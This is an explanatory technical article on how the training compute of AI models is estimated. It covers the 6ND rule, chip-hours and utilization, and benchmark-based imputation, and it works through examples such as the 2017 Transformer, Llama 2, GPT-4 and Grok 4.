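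Training compute, C, is approximately 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens processed in training. Chinchilla, a 2022 language model from DeepMind, has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so C ≈ 6 × 7×10^10 × 1.4×10^12 ≈ 5.9×10^23 FLOP. D includes repeated tokens. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the paper that introduced Chinchilla, lists 3.4 passes over Wikipedia within the 1.4 trillion tokens.

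### Where the 6 comes from

Most of the computation in a transformer is multiplying vectors (lists of numbers) by matrices of weights. A matrix that turns a vector of P numbers into a vector of M numbers contains P × M weights. For each token, the computer multiplies every weight by one of the inputs and adds the product to a running total. This takes 2 FLOP per weight, so the forward pass through the matrix takes 2PM FLOP per token.

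The backward pass computes gradients, the rates at which the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. The computer starts from the loss and moves down through the layers, so by the time it reaches this matrix it already has the gradients for the M outputs. It then does two calculations:

- To get the gradients for the weights, it multiplies each of the P inputs by each of the M output gradients and adds the results up over the batch. This takes 2PM FLOP per token.
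- To get the gradients for the inputs, which the layer below needs, it multiplies the M output gradients by the weights. This takes another 2PM.

The backward pass takes 4PM operations, and the forward and backward passes together take 6PM. How To Scale Your Model sums this over all the matrices in a transformer, which gives 6N operations per token and 6ND for the whole run.

The formula leaves out many small operations. The code in *Cerebras-GPT* (2023), which describes a family of open language models, counts 7 FLOP per value for each normalisation step and 20 for each value that goes through the activation function. In a layer 1,024 numbers wide, these operations add about 0.4% to the FLOP used by the matrix multiplications.

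DeepMind's researchers compared 6ND with a fuller count for six models with 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters. The fuller count was 0.99 to 1.10 times the 6ND estimate. For Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, the fuller count was 6.3×10^23 FLOP, 9% more than the 5.76×10^23 in Gopher's original report.

### When the backward pass is not twice the forward pass

The first layer of a network has no layer below it, so the computer can skip the gradients for its inputs. That layer's backward pass then takes only as many operations as its forward pass. The weight update, however, raises the ratio of backward to forward operations. After each batch, the computer adjusts every weight, which takes 2 FLOP per weight with the simplest method. If the batch is a single example, the update takes as many operations as a forward pass, and the ratio rises to 3:1.

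Epoch AI observed both effects in small test networks. In a network with 99.9% of its weights in the first layer, the ratio approached 1:1 as the batch size grew. In another with almost all its weights in later layers, the ratio fell from 3:1 to 2:1.

Neither exception matters much for large language models. Adam, a popular update method, takes about 18 FLOP per parameter per update, but with 25,000 tokens in a batch this adds only 18 / (6 × 25,000) ≈ 0.01% to training compute. The bottom layer of a language model is a lookup table, so the first matrix multiplication still has to pass gradients down to the table.

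Some sources use a backward-to-forward ratio other than 2:1. *ELECTRA* (2020), a paper on training language models efficiently, assumes that the backward pass takes as much compute as the forward pass because each matrix multiplication takes the same amount in both. However, the backward pass has two multiplications for each one in the forward pass. ELECTRA's method therefore gives 4 FLOP per weight per token, and its totals need to be multiplied by 1.5 to be comparable with 6ND. Epoch AI's guide uses 2:1 in its main text, but the formulas in its appendix on recurrent networks multiply the forward pass by 3.5 instead of 3, which makes the result 17% higher.

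*Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) multiplies the operations in the forward pass by 4 instead of 3 because it includes gradient checkpointing, a way of saving memory. The backward pass needs the intermediate results of the forward pass, which can take up a lot of memory. *How To Scale Your Model* gives an example of 84 terabytes for a 64-layer model. Engineers can discard most of these results and compute them again when needed. If the computer repeats the whole forward pass, training takes 8 FLOP per parameter per token, a third more than the 6 FLOP assumed in 6ND.

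*Cerebras-GPT* leaves recomputation out of its operation count and calls the result "Algorithmic FLOPs". This count is better for comparing models, because repeating a calculation to save memory doesn't improve the model.

### Operations follow connections

The table gives the cost of a forward pass through common layers, based on Epoch AI's formulas. Multiplying by three gives the training cost.

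| Layer | Weights | FLOP in a forward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, a inputs and b outputs | ab | 2ab per token or example |
| Convolutional, f filters of size k × k × c, output grid h × w | k²cf | 2k²cf × hw per image |
| LSTM (a recurrent layer), a inputs and b outputs | 4(a + b)b | 8(a + b)b per token |
| Attention, width d, context of L tokens | 4d² | 8d² + 4Ld per token |
| Input embedding, vocabulary V, width d | Vd | 0 |
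| Output layer, width d, vocabulary V | Vd | 2Vd per token |

In a fully connected layer, each weight is used for one connection between an input and an output, and each connection requires 2 FLOP. A convolutional layer slides the same small filters across an image, so it reuses each weight for a separate connection at every position. The number of operations depends on the number of connections, which in a convolutional layer can be thousands of times the number of weights.

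A layer's share of a network's compute can differ greatly from its share of the weights, as in OpenAI's 2018 count for DQN, a network that plays Atari games. The first layer has 16 filters of 8×8×3, or 3,072 weights, and applies them at 20 × 20 positions. This takes 1.23 million multiply-adds, which is 48% of the network's 2.55 million, although the layer has only 0.5% of the weights. Applying 6ND to DQN, with images in place of tokens, would underestimate its compute by a factor of 3.8. OpenAI's own total is too high because it triples the forward pass for every layer, although the first layer needs no input gradients. Correcting this lowers the total by 16%.

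Convolution formulas are easy to get wrong. Epoch AI's documentation gives the forward cost as 2H²W²CD/S², where H × W × C is the size of the input, D is the number of filters and S is the stride, the number of points the filter moves at each step. The height and width should not be squared, and the filter size is missing. The layer table in Epoch AI's guide has the correct formula, but a worked example in the same guide uses the wrong one. The example applies 16 filters of 5×5×5 to images of 400 × 400 points with a stride of 2, which gives a 200 × 200 output. The correct count is

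2 × 5² × 5 × 16 × 200 × 200 = 1.6×10^8 FLOP per image,

but the guide has 1.024×10^12, which is 6,400 times as much. It concludes that the convolution dominates the network, when in fact the LSTM layer after it takes eight times as many operations. With the correct formula, the training total falls from 7.9×10^18 FLOP to 1.1×10^16.

Input embeddings have many weights but require no arithmetic. The embedding matrix has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and the computer copies the row it needs. The output layer may have a matrix of the same size, but it has to multiply by the whole matrix to score every possible next token. Many models use a single matrix for both jobs, in which case its weights are included once in the parameter count N.

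Researchers differ in how they count the embedding and output-layer weights. DeepMind's researchers counted the embedding lookup as a full matrix multiplication, while Kaplan and colleagues left out both the embeddings and the output layer. As *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) points out, both choices lead to C = 6ND, so N can include different weights in different papers.

How the vocabulary matrices are counted matters most for small models. With Kaplan and colleagues' vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, a model with 12 layers of width 768 has 85 million weights in its layers and 39 million in its output matrix, so leaving out the output matrix misses 31% of the matrix multiplications. The effect is slight in large models. According to How To Scale Your Model's *Training LLaMA 3 on TPUs*, the vocabulary matrices of Meta's Llama 3 70B hold 2.1 billion of its 70.4 billion parameters. Half of those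 2.1 billion are input embeddings, so including them overstates the compute by only 1.5%.

### When the context is long

Attention is the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens. For each token, the model computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. It compares the token's query with the keys of the L tokens in the context, then uses the scores to take a weighted average of their values.

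Four weight matrices produce the queries, keys, values and final output, and 6ND includes them. The comparisons and averages multiply computed vectors by each other rather than by weights, so 6ND doesn't include them. *OCCAM* (2026), a paper on models of single cells, counts 2L²d FLOP for comparing all the tokens in a sequence and another 2L²d for averaging the values. Adding the two and dividing by the L tokens gives the 4Ld per token in the table.

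A standard transformer layer also has a feed-forward block, two fully connected layers that widen the vector to 4d and shrink it again. With this block, a layer has 12d² weights, which take 24d² FLOP per token. The attention term adds the fraction

4Ld / 24d² = L / 6d.

For a model 8,192 wide, a context of 4,096 tokens adds 8% to the 6ND estimate. A context of 131,072 tokens adds 267%, so 6ND would give just over a quarter of the true figure.

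How To Scale Your Model puts the fraction at L/8d because it assumes a feed-forward block with three matrices instead of two, which adds operations to the rest of the layer. Kaplan and colleagues' formula gives L/12d, half the Megatron paper's figure. That is the right average if each token attends only to the tokens before it and the software skips the later ones.

The attention term was small for early language models. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the GPT-3 paper, ignored it because it was typically below 10% of total compute. It was still modest for Apertus, an open model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, mostly with a context of 4,096. *Apertus* (2025) counts each operation separately and gets 6.74×10^24 FLOP, 7% more than the 6.3×10^24 from 6ND.

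In small models with very long contexts, attention can account for nearly all the compute. *Pixel-Resolved Long-Context Learning for Turbulence at Exascale* (2025) estimates that, for the same amount of data, training a 5-million-parameter model with a context of 1 million tokens takes about as much compute as training a 1-billion-parameter model with a context of 57,000 tokens. According to the 6ND formula, the larger model would take 200 times as much.

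### Active and total parameters

In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. The other experts aren't used for that token, so N must count only the active parameters. Nemotron 3 Ultra has 550 billion parameters, of which 55 billion are active. Using the total would give 6.6×10^25 FLOP and wrongly put the run above the European Union's threshold of 10^25.

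The same rule applies to models that split their work between an encoder, which reads the input text, and a decoder, which writes the output. Each token goes through only one of the two. The GPT-3 paper therefore counts half the parameters of T5, a Google model of this kind, as active for each token. For the 220-million-parameter version trained on a trillion tokens, this gives 3 × 2.2×10^8 × 10^12 = 6.6×10^20 FLOP, half of what 6ND gives if N includes all the parameters.

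By contrast, 6ND underestimates compute for models that reuse weights. ALBERT, a compact language model, uses the same weights in every layer, so it multiplies by each weight several times per token.

### A worked example: the 2017 Transformer

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer as a translation model. Three published figures for the training compute of the larger version, Transformer (big), range from 7×10^18 to 2.3×10^19 FLOP.

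The model has six encoder layers, each with one attention block and one feed-forward block, and six decoder layers, each with two attention blocks and one feed-forward block. Its width is 1,024, which the feed-forward blocks widen to 4,096, and its English–German vocabulary has about 37,000 tokens. Training took 300,000 steps, each with about 25,000 source tokens and 25,000 target tokens, for a total of about 7.5×10^9 source–target token pairs.

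With an average sentence length of 20 tokens, which is Epoch AI's assumption, the forward pass for one pair takes:

- Attention: 18 × (8 × 1,024² + 4 × 20 × 1,024) = 1.52×10^8 FLOP
- Feed-forward: 12 × 4 × 1,024 × 4,096 = 2.01×10^8 FLOP
- Output layer: 2 × 1,024 × 37,000 = 7.6×10^7 FLOP

The sum is 4.30×10^8 FLOP. Tripling it for the backward pass and multiplying by the number of pairs gives

3 × 4.30×10^8 × 7.5×10^9 = 9.7×10^18 FLOP.

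The sentence length hardly matters here. At 100 tokens, the total would rise by 1.4%.

The short formula, 6ND, gives nearly the same answer. The model has N = 213 million parameters and was trained on D = 7.5 billion pairs of source and target tokens, so the estimate is 6 × 2.13×10^8 × 7.5×10^9 = 9.6×10^18 operations. D counts pairs because the source token uses only the encoder and the target token uses only the decoder. Counting all 15 billion tokens would double the result.

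Epoch AI's worked example reaches only 6.97×10^18 FLOP, partly because it sets the input width of the attention blocks to 64. That is the width of the queries, keys and values in each of the 16 parallel attention heads. Vaswani and colleagues specify that the matrices producing these vectors take the full 1,024 numbers as input. Correcting the width raises the compute for an attention block from 2.6×10^6 to 8.5×10^6 FLOP per token, and raises the training total by 34%, to 9.34×10^18 FLOP. The rest of the gap comes from the vocabulary size, which Epoch AI sets at 30,000.

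The mistake is hard to spot because Epoch AI's parameter count for the same model is about 210 million, close to the published 213 million. The count is close because two errors nearly cancel. The wrong width removes 53 million weights from the attention blocks, but the calculation also counts the model's single shared vocabulary matrix three times, which adds 61 million.

| Figure for Transformer (big) | Method | FLOP |
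|---|---|---|
| Vaswani and colleagues | Chip time at nearly full speed | 2.3×10^19 |
| OpenAI | Not stated | 7.7×10^18 |
| Epoch AI, as published | Counting, attention input width of 64 | 6.97×10^18 |
| Epoch AI, corrected width | Counting, vocabulary of 30,000 | 9.34×10^18 |
| Full count above | Counting, vocabulary of 37,000 | 9.7×10^18 |
| 6ND | 213 million parameters, 7.5 billion pairs | 9.6×10^18 |

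Vaswani and colleagues estimated training compute from chip speed and training time rather than by counting operations. They used eight P100 chips for 3.5 days and assumed 9.5×10^12 FLOP/s per chip, which gives 8 × 302,400 s × 9.5×10^12 FLOP/s = 2.3×10^19 FLOP. They described 9.5×10^12 FLOP/s as the chip's sustained speed, but it is close to the rated peak. The full operation count implies that the chips averaged 42% of that speed, so the paper's estimate is about 2.4 times too high.

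OpenAI did not show how it calculated its figure of 0.089 petaflop/s-days. The figure is about a third of the paper's 2.3×10^19 FLOP, which equals 0.266 petaflop/s-days. OpenAI usually assumed 33% utilization when it worked from chip time, so its estimate probably relies on the same hardware data and is not an independent check on the count.

A 34% correction is barely visible on a chart that spans many orders of magnitude (OOM). It comes to 0.13 OOM, and Epoch AI allows a factor of three either way for even its most confident estimates. The error matters more for anyone who uses the example as a template, because it leaves out about 70% of the operations in every attention block.

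### Why automatic counters miss the backward pass

The counting tools that Hobbhahn compared, on 13 image-recognition networks, generally agreed on the forward pass. The backward pass was much harder.

Many tools that count operations in PyTorch miss the backward pass because of how they track the model's modules. They attach a small function, called a hook, that runs whenever a module performs its forward step. The tool then applies a formula for that type of layer, based on the sizes of the inputs. PyTorch generates the backward pass automatically, without calling the modules' forward steps again, so the hooks don't run. The fvcore tool has a similar limit. According to Detectron2's *Source code for fvcore.nn.jit_analysis*, it traces only the execution of the model's forward function.

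In Hobbhahn's tests, Nvidia's profiler, which records what the chip does as it runs, included the backward pass but missed some operations and counted others more than once, in one case 16 times. For some networks, its count for a batch of 64 images was not 64 times its count for one. After Hobbhahn removed the duplicates, convolutional and fully connected layers showed a 2:1 ratio of operations in the backward pass to those in the forward pass. MobileNet and EfficientNet still gave implausible results, probably because the profiler miscounted a type of layer they share. Hobbhahn had not repeated the tests with newer profilers when a reader later asked about them.

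Counters have since improved. *The "Ideal" PyTorch FLOP Counter (with __torch_dispatch__)*, a post on PyTorch's developer forum, describes a way to intercept each basic operation just before it runs, in both the forward and backward passes. PyTorch now includes a counter that works this way. However, according to PyTorch's *FlopCounterMode* documentation, an operation counts as zero if the tool has no formula for it and cannot break it down into operations it supports. A custom attention routine could therefore be left out of the total without an error message. If the model uses gradient checkpointing, the counter also includes the repeated operations, so a correct count can exceed 6ND.

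In *Issues on pytorch profiler FLOPs counting with with_flops=True*, a forum user reports that PyTorch's separate profiler gave many operations a count of zero while counting simple additions.

The usual remedy is to measure one forward pass, check the result against a layer of known size, and multiply by three. The last step is easy to forget. *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for methods of analysing scaling, uses the factor of 6 for language models, but it also describes measuring a forward pass with PyTorch's counter and multiplying by the number of training samples. Without the factor of three, that product is a third of the training compute.

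## How is training compute estimated from chips and time, or when little is disclosed?

Counting operations requires a model's size and the amount of data it processed, and many developers publish neither. Some do report which chips they used and for how long, which allows a different calculation:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give this formula as one of two ways to check a model against the AI Act's thresholds. If the number of chips changes during training, the developer applies the formula to each period and adds the results. Many papers report the product of the first two terms, as chip-hours or chip-days.

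Outsiders rarely have all four numbers and usually have to guess the utilization. Epoch AI's database of 3,731 models records the number of chips for 860 of them, the training time for 558 and some measure of utilization for at most 88.

Estimating training compute from chips and time suits developers better than outsiders, because developers can measure their own utilization. *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) recommends it as the main method for regulators. It works for any training technique, and developers don't have to reveal their architecture or data. But it counts everything the chips did, so it can't separate the compute used by different techniques running on the same chips.

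### Reading a data sheet

A chip's peak speed depends on the number format. The table shows four lines from Nvidia's data sheet for the SXM version of the H100, which is used in large servers. The last column shows the effect of using each printed figure to estimate compute for an ordinary 16-bit training run.

| Format | Printed speed (10^12 FLOP/s) | Speed without sparsity | Error for a 16-bit run |
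|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 (32-bit) | 67 | 67 | 15 times too low |
| TF32 (shortened 32-bit) | 989* | 495 | None, by coincidence |
| BF16 or FP16 (16-bit) | 1,979* | 989 | 2 times too high |
| FP8 (8-bit) | 3,958* | 1,979 | 4 times too high |

The asterisks are easy to overlook. In a footnote to another version of the data sheet, Nvidia (2024) explains that the starred speeds are "with sparsity" and are half as high without it. The chip reaches them only if half the weights in every small group are zero, which lets it skip those multiplications. Epoch AI's guide treats the sparse rating as relevant only to inference. For a normal 16-bit run on H100s, the right peak is 989×10^12 FLOP/s, the figure the European Commission uses in its example.

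The 989 in the data sheet is a different figure, the sparse rating for TF32. Nvidia's product page also advertises "one petaflop" for TF32, about twice what the chip can do on ordinary matrices in that format.

Using the wrong peak rating doesn't change the compute estimate if utilization is calculated from the same rating. A chip that performs 4×10^14 useful FLOP/s achieves 40% of its dense rating or 20% of its sparse rating, and multiplying each rating by its utilization gives the same result. The estimate is twice as high as it should be when someone combines the sparse rating from the data sheet with a typical 40% utilization from a paper that used the dense rating.

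If a paper doesn't name the number format, Epoch AI's guide suggests assuming 32-bit for work before 2019, when 16-bit training was rare. For large models from companies, it suggests assuming the fastest suitable 16-bit format, since companies can save a lot of money by optimising training and have engineers to do it. Academic work is harder to judge. Most of the PhD students Epoch AI asked had not tried to optimise their runs, so the format depended on their software's default settings. In mid-2020, PyTorch began to use 16-bit arithmetic automatically on hardware that supported it.

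When the chip is unknown, the guide offers yearly averages, but these can mislead. Its 16-bit average for 2019 is 4.2×10^14 FLOP/s. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) lists Nvidia's V100 at 1.25×10^14 and the A100, released in 2020, at 3.12×10^14. The average is higher than either, perhaps because some entries describe boards with several chips. Using it for a model trained on V100s would overestimate the compute by a factor of 3.4.

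### Two measures of utilization

Chips spend much of a training run waiting for data from memory or other chips, and some calculations cannot start until others finish. Utilization accounts for these losses, but it can be defined in two ways.

Model FLOP utilization (MFU) counts only the operations that training the model requires. For a language model with a short context, this is

MFU = (6 × active parameters × tokens per second) / (chips × peak FLOP/s).

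Hardware FLOP utilization (HFU) counts every operation that the chips perform. HFU is higher than model FLOP utilization (MFU) when engineers use gradient checkpointing, because HFU includes the repeated operations and MFU doesn't. If the chips repeat the whole forward pass, HFU is 8/6, or 4/3, of MFU.

Suppose 1,000 A100s train a 70-billion-parameter model at 300,000 tokens per second. Training at this speed requires 6 × 7×10^10 × 3×10^5 = 1.26×10^17 FLOP/s, and the chips' combined peak is 3.12×10^17, so MFU is 40%. With full recomputation, the chips actually perform 1.68×10^17 FLOP/s, and HFU is 54%.

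An estimate from chips and time is comparable with 6ND only if it uses MFU. The European Commission also tells developers to leave out recomputation. A developer who used HFU with full recomputation would overstate training compute by a third. That excess is 25% of the reported figure, which leaves little room for other errors within the 30% margin the Commission allows.

Authors don't always make clear which measure of utilization they mean. Epoch AI's guide cites utilization of 43–52% from the Megatron-LM experiments by researchers at Nvidia, Stanford and Microsoft. The researchers counted a repeated forward pass, which MFU excludes, so the corresponding MFU is 32–39%. Cottier and colleagues give an MFU of 48% for BLOOM, an open language model with 176 billion parameters. That figure is BLOOM's throughput of 150×10^12 FLOP/s per chip divided by the A100's peak of 312×10^12, but it's unclear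 from this calculation whether the throughput included recomputation.

### What utilization do real runs achieve?

OpenAI assumed 33% utilization in its 2018 work. Epoch AI's guide recommends assuming 30% for large language models and 40% for other networks, while its current documentation gives 30–50% for large distributed runs. Erben and colleagues give 20–60% for language models.

Reported values span most of that range. According to the guide, GPT-3 reached 25%, Google's translation model GShard 39%, and LaMDA, a Google dialogue model, 56.5%. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, trained on 16,384 H100s, achieved about 40%. Small networks on a single chip can reach higher values because no data has to move between chips. Epoch AI measured 30–75% for image-recognition networks in that setting and considers anything above 75% very unlikely.

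Hardware failures can also lower average utilization. When a chip fails, engineers restart the run from a saved copy of the model and lose the work done since that copy was saved. These losses vary a lot. Llama 3's training had a failure about every three hours, but Erben and colleagues estimate that this reduced utilization by only about 1%.

The European Commission assumes 50% in its worked examples, and in at least one of them this looks far too high. Its "Model H" has 1 billion parameters and took 370,000 H100-hours, which gives

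370,000 × 3,600 s × 9.89×10^14 FLOP/s × 0.5 = 6.6×10^23 FLOP.

By the 6ND rule, a model of that size would need about 110 trillion tokens to use so much compute. The largest token count for any other language model in the Commission's list is 36 trillion. If Model H also processed 36 trillion, its training took 2.2×10^23 FLOP and the chips averaged 16% of their rated speed. Some of the chip-hours may also have gone to work other than training the model itself. This quick check is worth doing whenever the parameter count is public, even if the token count is not.

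### Image GPT and Llama 2

By OpenAI's account, the large version of Image GPT took roughly 2,500 V100-days to train. Epoch AI assumed 16-bit arithmetic because a company had trained a large model. For that format, the V100's rated speed is 125×10^12 FLOP/s, but only if the network can make full use of the chip's matrix units, which work best when the dimensions of the matrices are multiples of 8. Epoch AI would normally have assumed 30–40% utilization and chose the lower end for this reason:

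2,500 days × 86,400 s/day × 1.25×10^14 FLOP/s × 0.3 = 8.1×10^21 FLOP

At 40%, the result would be 1.08×10^22. The choice within the usual range therefore changes the estimate by a third, much less than a mistake about the number format could.

Meta published enough about Llama 2-70B, its 2023 language model, for both methods. Training took 1,720,320 hours on A100s, which Epoch AI combined with an assumed utilization of 40%:

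1,720,320 h × 3,600 s/h × 3.12×10^14 FLOP/s × 0.4 = 7.7×10^23 FLOP

The model has 70 billion parameters and went through 2 trillion tokens once, so counting operations gives

6 × 7×10^10 × 2×10^12 = 8.4×10^23 FLOP.

The results differ by 9%. If the operation count is right, the chips ran at 43.5% of their rated speed instead of 40%.

The Llama 2 paper also reports a cumulative 3.3 million chip-hours for the whole family of models. Using that total for the 70-billion-parameter model alone would give 1.5×10^24 FLOP, nearly twice the right figure.

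Epoch AI's database lists 8.1×10^23 FLOP for the model, about halfway between the two estimates, and a utilization of 41.9%. Dividing 8.1×10^23 by what the chips could have done at full speed gives exactly 41.9%, so the utilization appears to have been calculated from the compute estimate and can't serve as evidence for it. Estimating compute from chip-hours can be circular too, because Cottier and colleagues sometimes calculated chip-hours by dividing a model's estimated FLOP by the speed its chips achieved.

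### How closely do the two methods agree?

Epoch AI calculated training compute both ways for a few models with enough public information. The two estimates never differed by more than a factor of 1.7. Erben and colleagues repeated the comparison with models from Epoch AI's database and found similar results.

Guessing the utilization would produce a discrepancy of about a factor of 1.7, since 50% is 1.7 times 30%. This agreement supports using either method for a well-documented model, but it is weaker evidence for models with less disclosure, because when a developer publishes parameters, tokens, chips and training time, there is little to guess. For the 2017 Transformer, the chip-time estimate was 2.4 times the operation count, because Vaswani and colleagues assumed the chips ran at nearly full speed.

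### Working from a cluster or a budget

When a developer discloses almost nothing, analysts try to estimate the chip-hours from outside evidence. They may learn the size of the company's cluster from news reports or satellite images, and the rough timing of the run from release dates. Erben and colleagues estimate that a leading training run usually lasts two to four months.

Epoch AI did this for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025. From images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona and an outside estimate of its size, it inferred a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s. It thought the run probably lasted from May to September 2024, or 90 to 165 days. Epoch AI used these figures to estimate cost, but they also give a range for compute. At 40% of the dense 16-bit rating, the small cluster and short run give

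40,000 × 90 × 86,400 s × 9.89×10^14 FLOP/s × 0.4 = 1.2×10^26 FLOP,

and the large cluster and long run give 5.6×10^26. Epoch AI regards each input's low value as having a 10% chance of being too high, and each high value as having a 10% chance of being too low. If the inputs are independent, both are less likely to be at an extreme together, so this range for compute is wider than the ranges for its inputs.

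If the chip count and training time are unknown, compute can be estimated from the training budget. Anthropic's comments suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. At $2 per H100-hour, $30 million buys 15 million hours, which at 40% utilization gives 2.1×10^25 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic. But "a few tens of millions" could mean $20 million or $60 million, and the hourly price and number format are also guesses. Epoch AI gives a range of 1.1×10^25 to 1.0×10^26 FLOP.

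Developers sometimes compare a new model's training compute with that of an earlier model. Inflection, an AI company, wrote that its Inflection-2.5 took 40% of the compute of GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1×10^25 FLOP, which would put Inflection-2.5 at 8.4×10^24, just below the European Union's threshold. That figure depends on an estimate for a model that Inflection didn't build. Epoch AI instead lists Inflection-2.5 at 1.0×10^25, because it assumes that Inflection used at least as much compute as for the weaker Inflection-2, whose compute the company had published.

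### Estimating compute from benchmark scores

If there is no usable evidence about hardware, data or cost, Epoch AI can work backwards from how well a language model performs. The procedure, which it calls imputation, has four steps:

1. Collect scores on many benchmarks, both for the undisclosed model and for models with known training compute.
2. For each benchmark, fit an S-shaped curve, called a sigmoid, to the known models' scores as a function of their compute.
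3. Read each curve in reverse to find the compute that corresponds to the undisclosed model's score.
4. Take the median of the results across benchmarks.

A simple sigmoid for a benchmark scored from 0 to 1 is

ln(s / (1 − s)) = b · (log₁₀ C − m),

where s is the score, C is the compute, m sets the position of the curve and b its steepness. Solving for C gives the imputed compute. With b = 1.5, for example, a rise in score from 50% to 52% implies 13% more compute, while a rise from 95% to 97% implies 126% more. Scores near the top of a benchmark therefore say little about compute, and a few lucky answers can move the estimate a long way. Taking the median limits the damage that one such benchmark can do.

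The method assumes that the undisclosed model turned compute into performance about as efficiently as the reference models used to fit the curve. When Epoch AI applied it to leading models of 2024, it kept only reference models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. It didn't use the method for Google's later Gemini 2.0 Pro, because better algorithms would have made the compute estimate too high. It also excluded reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which can score higher without a larger training run because they compute for longer before they answer.

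To test the method, Epoch AI removed models with known compute from the data and imputed their compute from the remaining data. It removed the Llama 3 models below together.

| Model left out | True compute (FLOP) | Imputed compute (FLOP) | Imputed ÷ true |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0×10^24 | 4.6×10^24 | 4.6 |
| Qwen-2 | 3.0×10^24 | 3.4×10^24 | 1.1 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9×10^24 | 1.5×10^25 | 1.9 |
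| Llama 3, smallest | 7.2×10^23 | 3.5×10^23 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3, middle | 6.3×10^24 | 2.0×10^25 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3, largest | 3.8×10^25 | 4.6×10^25 | 1.2 |

Across all the tests, the average error was a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. That is accurate enough to place a model within an order of magnitude but too coarse to decide whether it passed a legal threshold. Two models in the table had used less than 10^25 FLOP but were estimated to have used more.

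Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP gives an imputed estimate of 6.4×10^25 FLOP for GPT-4.5, about half the lowest figure from the cluster calculation. The cluster may have been smaller or less efficient than assumed, but an error of that size would not be unusual for imputation either. When there is some evidence of both kinds, Epoch AI may combine them, as it did in estimating 5×10^25 FLOP for Gemini Ultra.

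Epoch AI advises leaving imputed figures out of any study of how benchmark scores depend on compute. An imputed figure is calculated by assuming that the model lies on a fitted curve relating scores to compute, so the model will land on or near that curve whatever its true compute was. Adding many such points makes the relationship look tighter than the evidence warrants. Imputed figures would also distort studies of algorithmic progress. If a developer found a way to reach the same score with a fifth of the compute, imputation would attribute the gain to extra compute. Epoch AI's database has a field for the estimation method, so researchers can filter these models out.

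### What the confidence labels mean

Epoch AI gives most of its records one of three labels. Each label stands for a 90% interval, expressed as a factor in either direction.

| Label | Interval | Range for an estimate of 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | ±3× (about 0.5 OOM) | 3.3×10^24 to 3×10^25 |
| Likely | ±10× (1 OOM) | 10^24 to 10^26 |
| Speculative | ±31× (about 1.5 OOM) | 3.2×10^23 to 3.1×10^26 |

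A record is Confident if the developer published the figure or all the inputs to it. A missing utilization figure doesn't change the label, because the usual range of 30–50% is narrow compared with a factor of three. If the number format is also missing, the record may drop to Likely. Speculative records rely mostly on plausible ranges for undisclosed inputs, such as the chips and the training time.

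Uncertainty about chip-hours usually matters more than uncertainty about utilization. Cottier and colleagues treat their chip-hour figures as accurate to within a factor of three. If the errors in the two quantities are independent, the logarithm of the combined error factor is the square root of the sum of their squared logarithms. Adding a 1.3-fold uncertainty in utilization therefore raises the total only from a factor of 3 to about 3.1.

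The labels are broad categories, and Epoch AI doesn't calculate them separately for each model. Each label describes whichever is least certain among training compute, parameter count and dataset size. A model with a well-supported compute figure could therefore still be labeled Speculative because nobody knows how many parameters it has.

### How Epoch AI estimated GPT-4

OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4's size, data or training compute. Much of what outsiders believe about them comes from Patel and Wong (2023), *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, a subscriber article from the research firm SemiAnalysis. *GPT-4 Tokens*, an online post of leaked figures, gives about 25,000 A100s running for 90 to 100 days at 32–36% MFU. It attributes part of the low utilization to frequent failures that forced OpenAI to restart from checkpoints.

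With the middle of each range, the formula gives

25,000 × 95 × 86,400 s × 3.12×10^14 FLOP/s × 0.34 = 2.2×10^25 FLOP.

The low ends give 1.9×10^25 and the high ends 2.4×10^25. Epoch AI's estimate, also based on hardware and duration, is 2.1×10^25. The post's own total of 2.15×10^25 adds little support because it may be the product of the same numbers.

The inputs leave a range of only about 25%, yet Epoch AI uses GPT-4 as its example of a Speculative estimate. That label's ±31× margin reflects doubt about whether the secondhand reports are right at all. Taken literally, it would run from 6.8×10^23 to 6.5×10^26 FLOP. The top of that range is hard to believe, because 25,000 A100s would need more than two and a half years to reach it even at full rated speed. Nvidia released the A100 in May 2020, and GPT-4 finished training 27 months later, in August 2022. To reach the top, OpenAI would have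 needed a far larger cluster than anyone has reported.

Other estimates build on this one. In an analysis for Epoch AI, Lee (2025) measures data-centre capacity in GPT-4 training runs and finds that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta data centre could complete 23 a month. If GPT-4 had taken twice as much compute as estimated, that figure would be about half as large.

### How Epoch AI estimated Grok 4

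Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took about 5×10^26 FLOP to train, using its predecessor, Grok 3, as a starting point. xAI had released some details of how it trained Grok 3, which Epoch AI puts at 4.6×10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI then made assumptions about how much xAI had scaled up training, and arrived at 246 million H100-hours for Grok 4. The estimates of hours and FLOP both depend largely on xAI's public statements, which Epoch AI warns are often vague.

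One of those statements concerned reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for reaching a goal. Palazzolo reports in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that xAI said it had used ten times as much compute on this stage for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. Grok 4's total depends on what share of Grok 3's compute went to reinforcement learning. If the rest of training stayed the same, Grok 4 would have used 5.0×10^26 FLOP if that share was 1%, and 8.7×10^26 if it was 10%.

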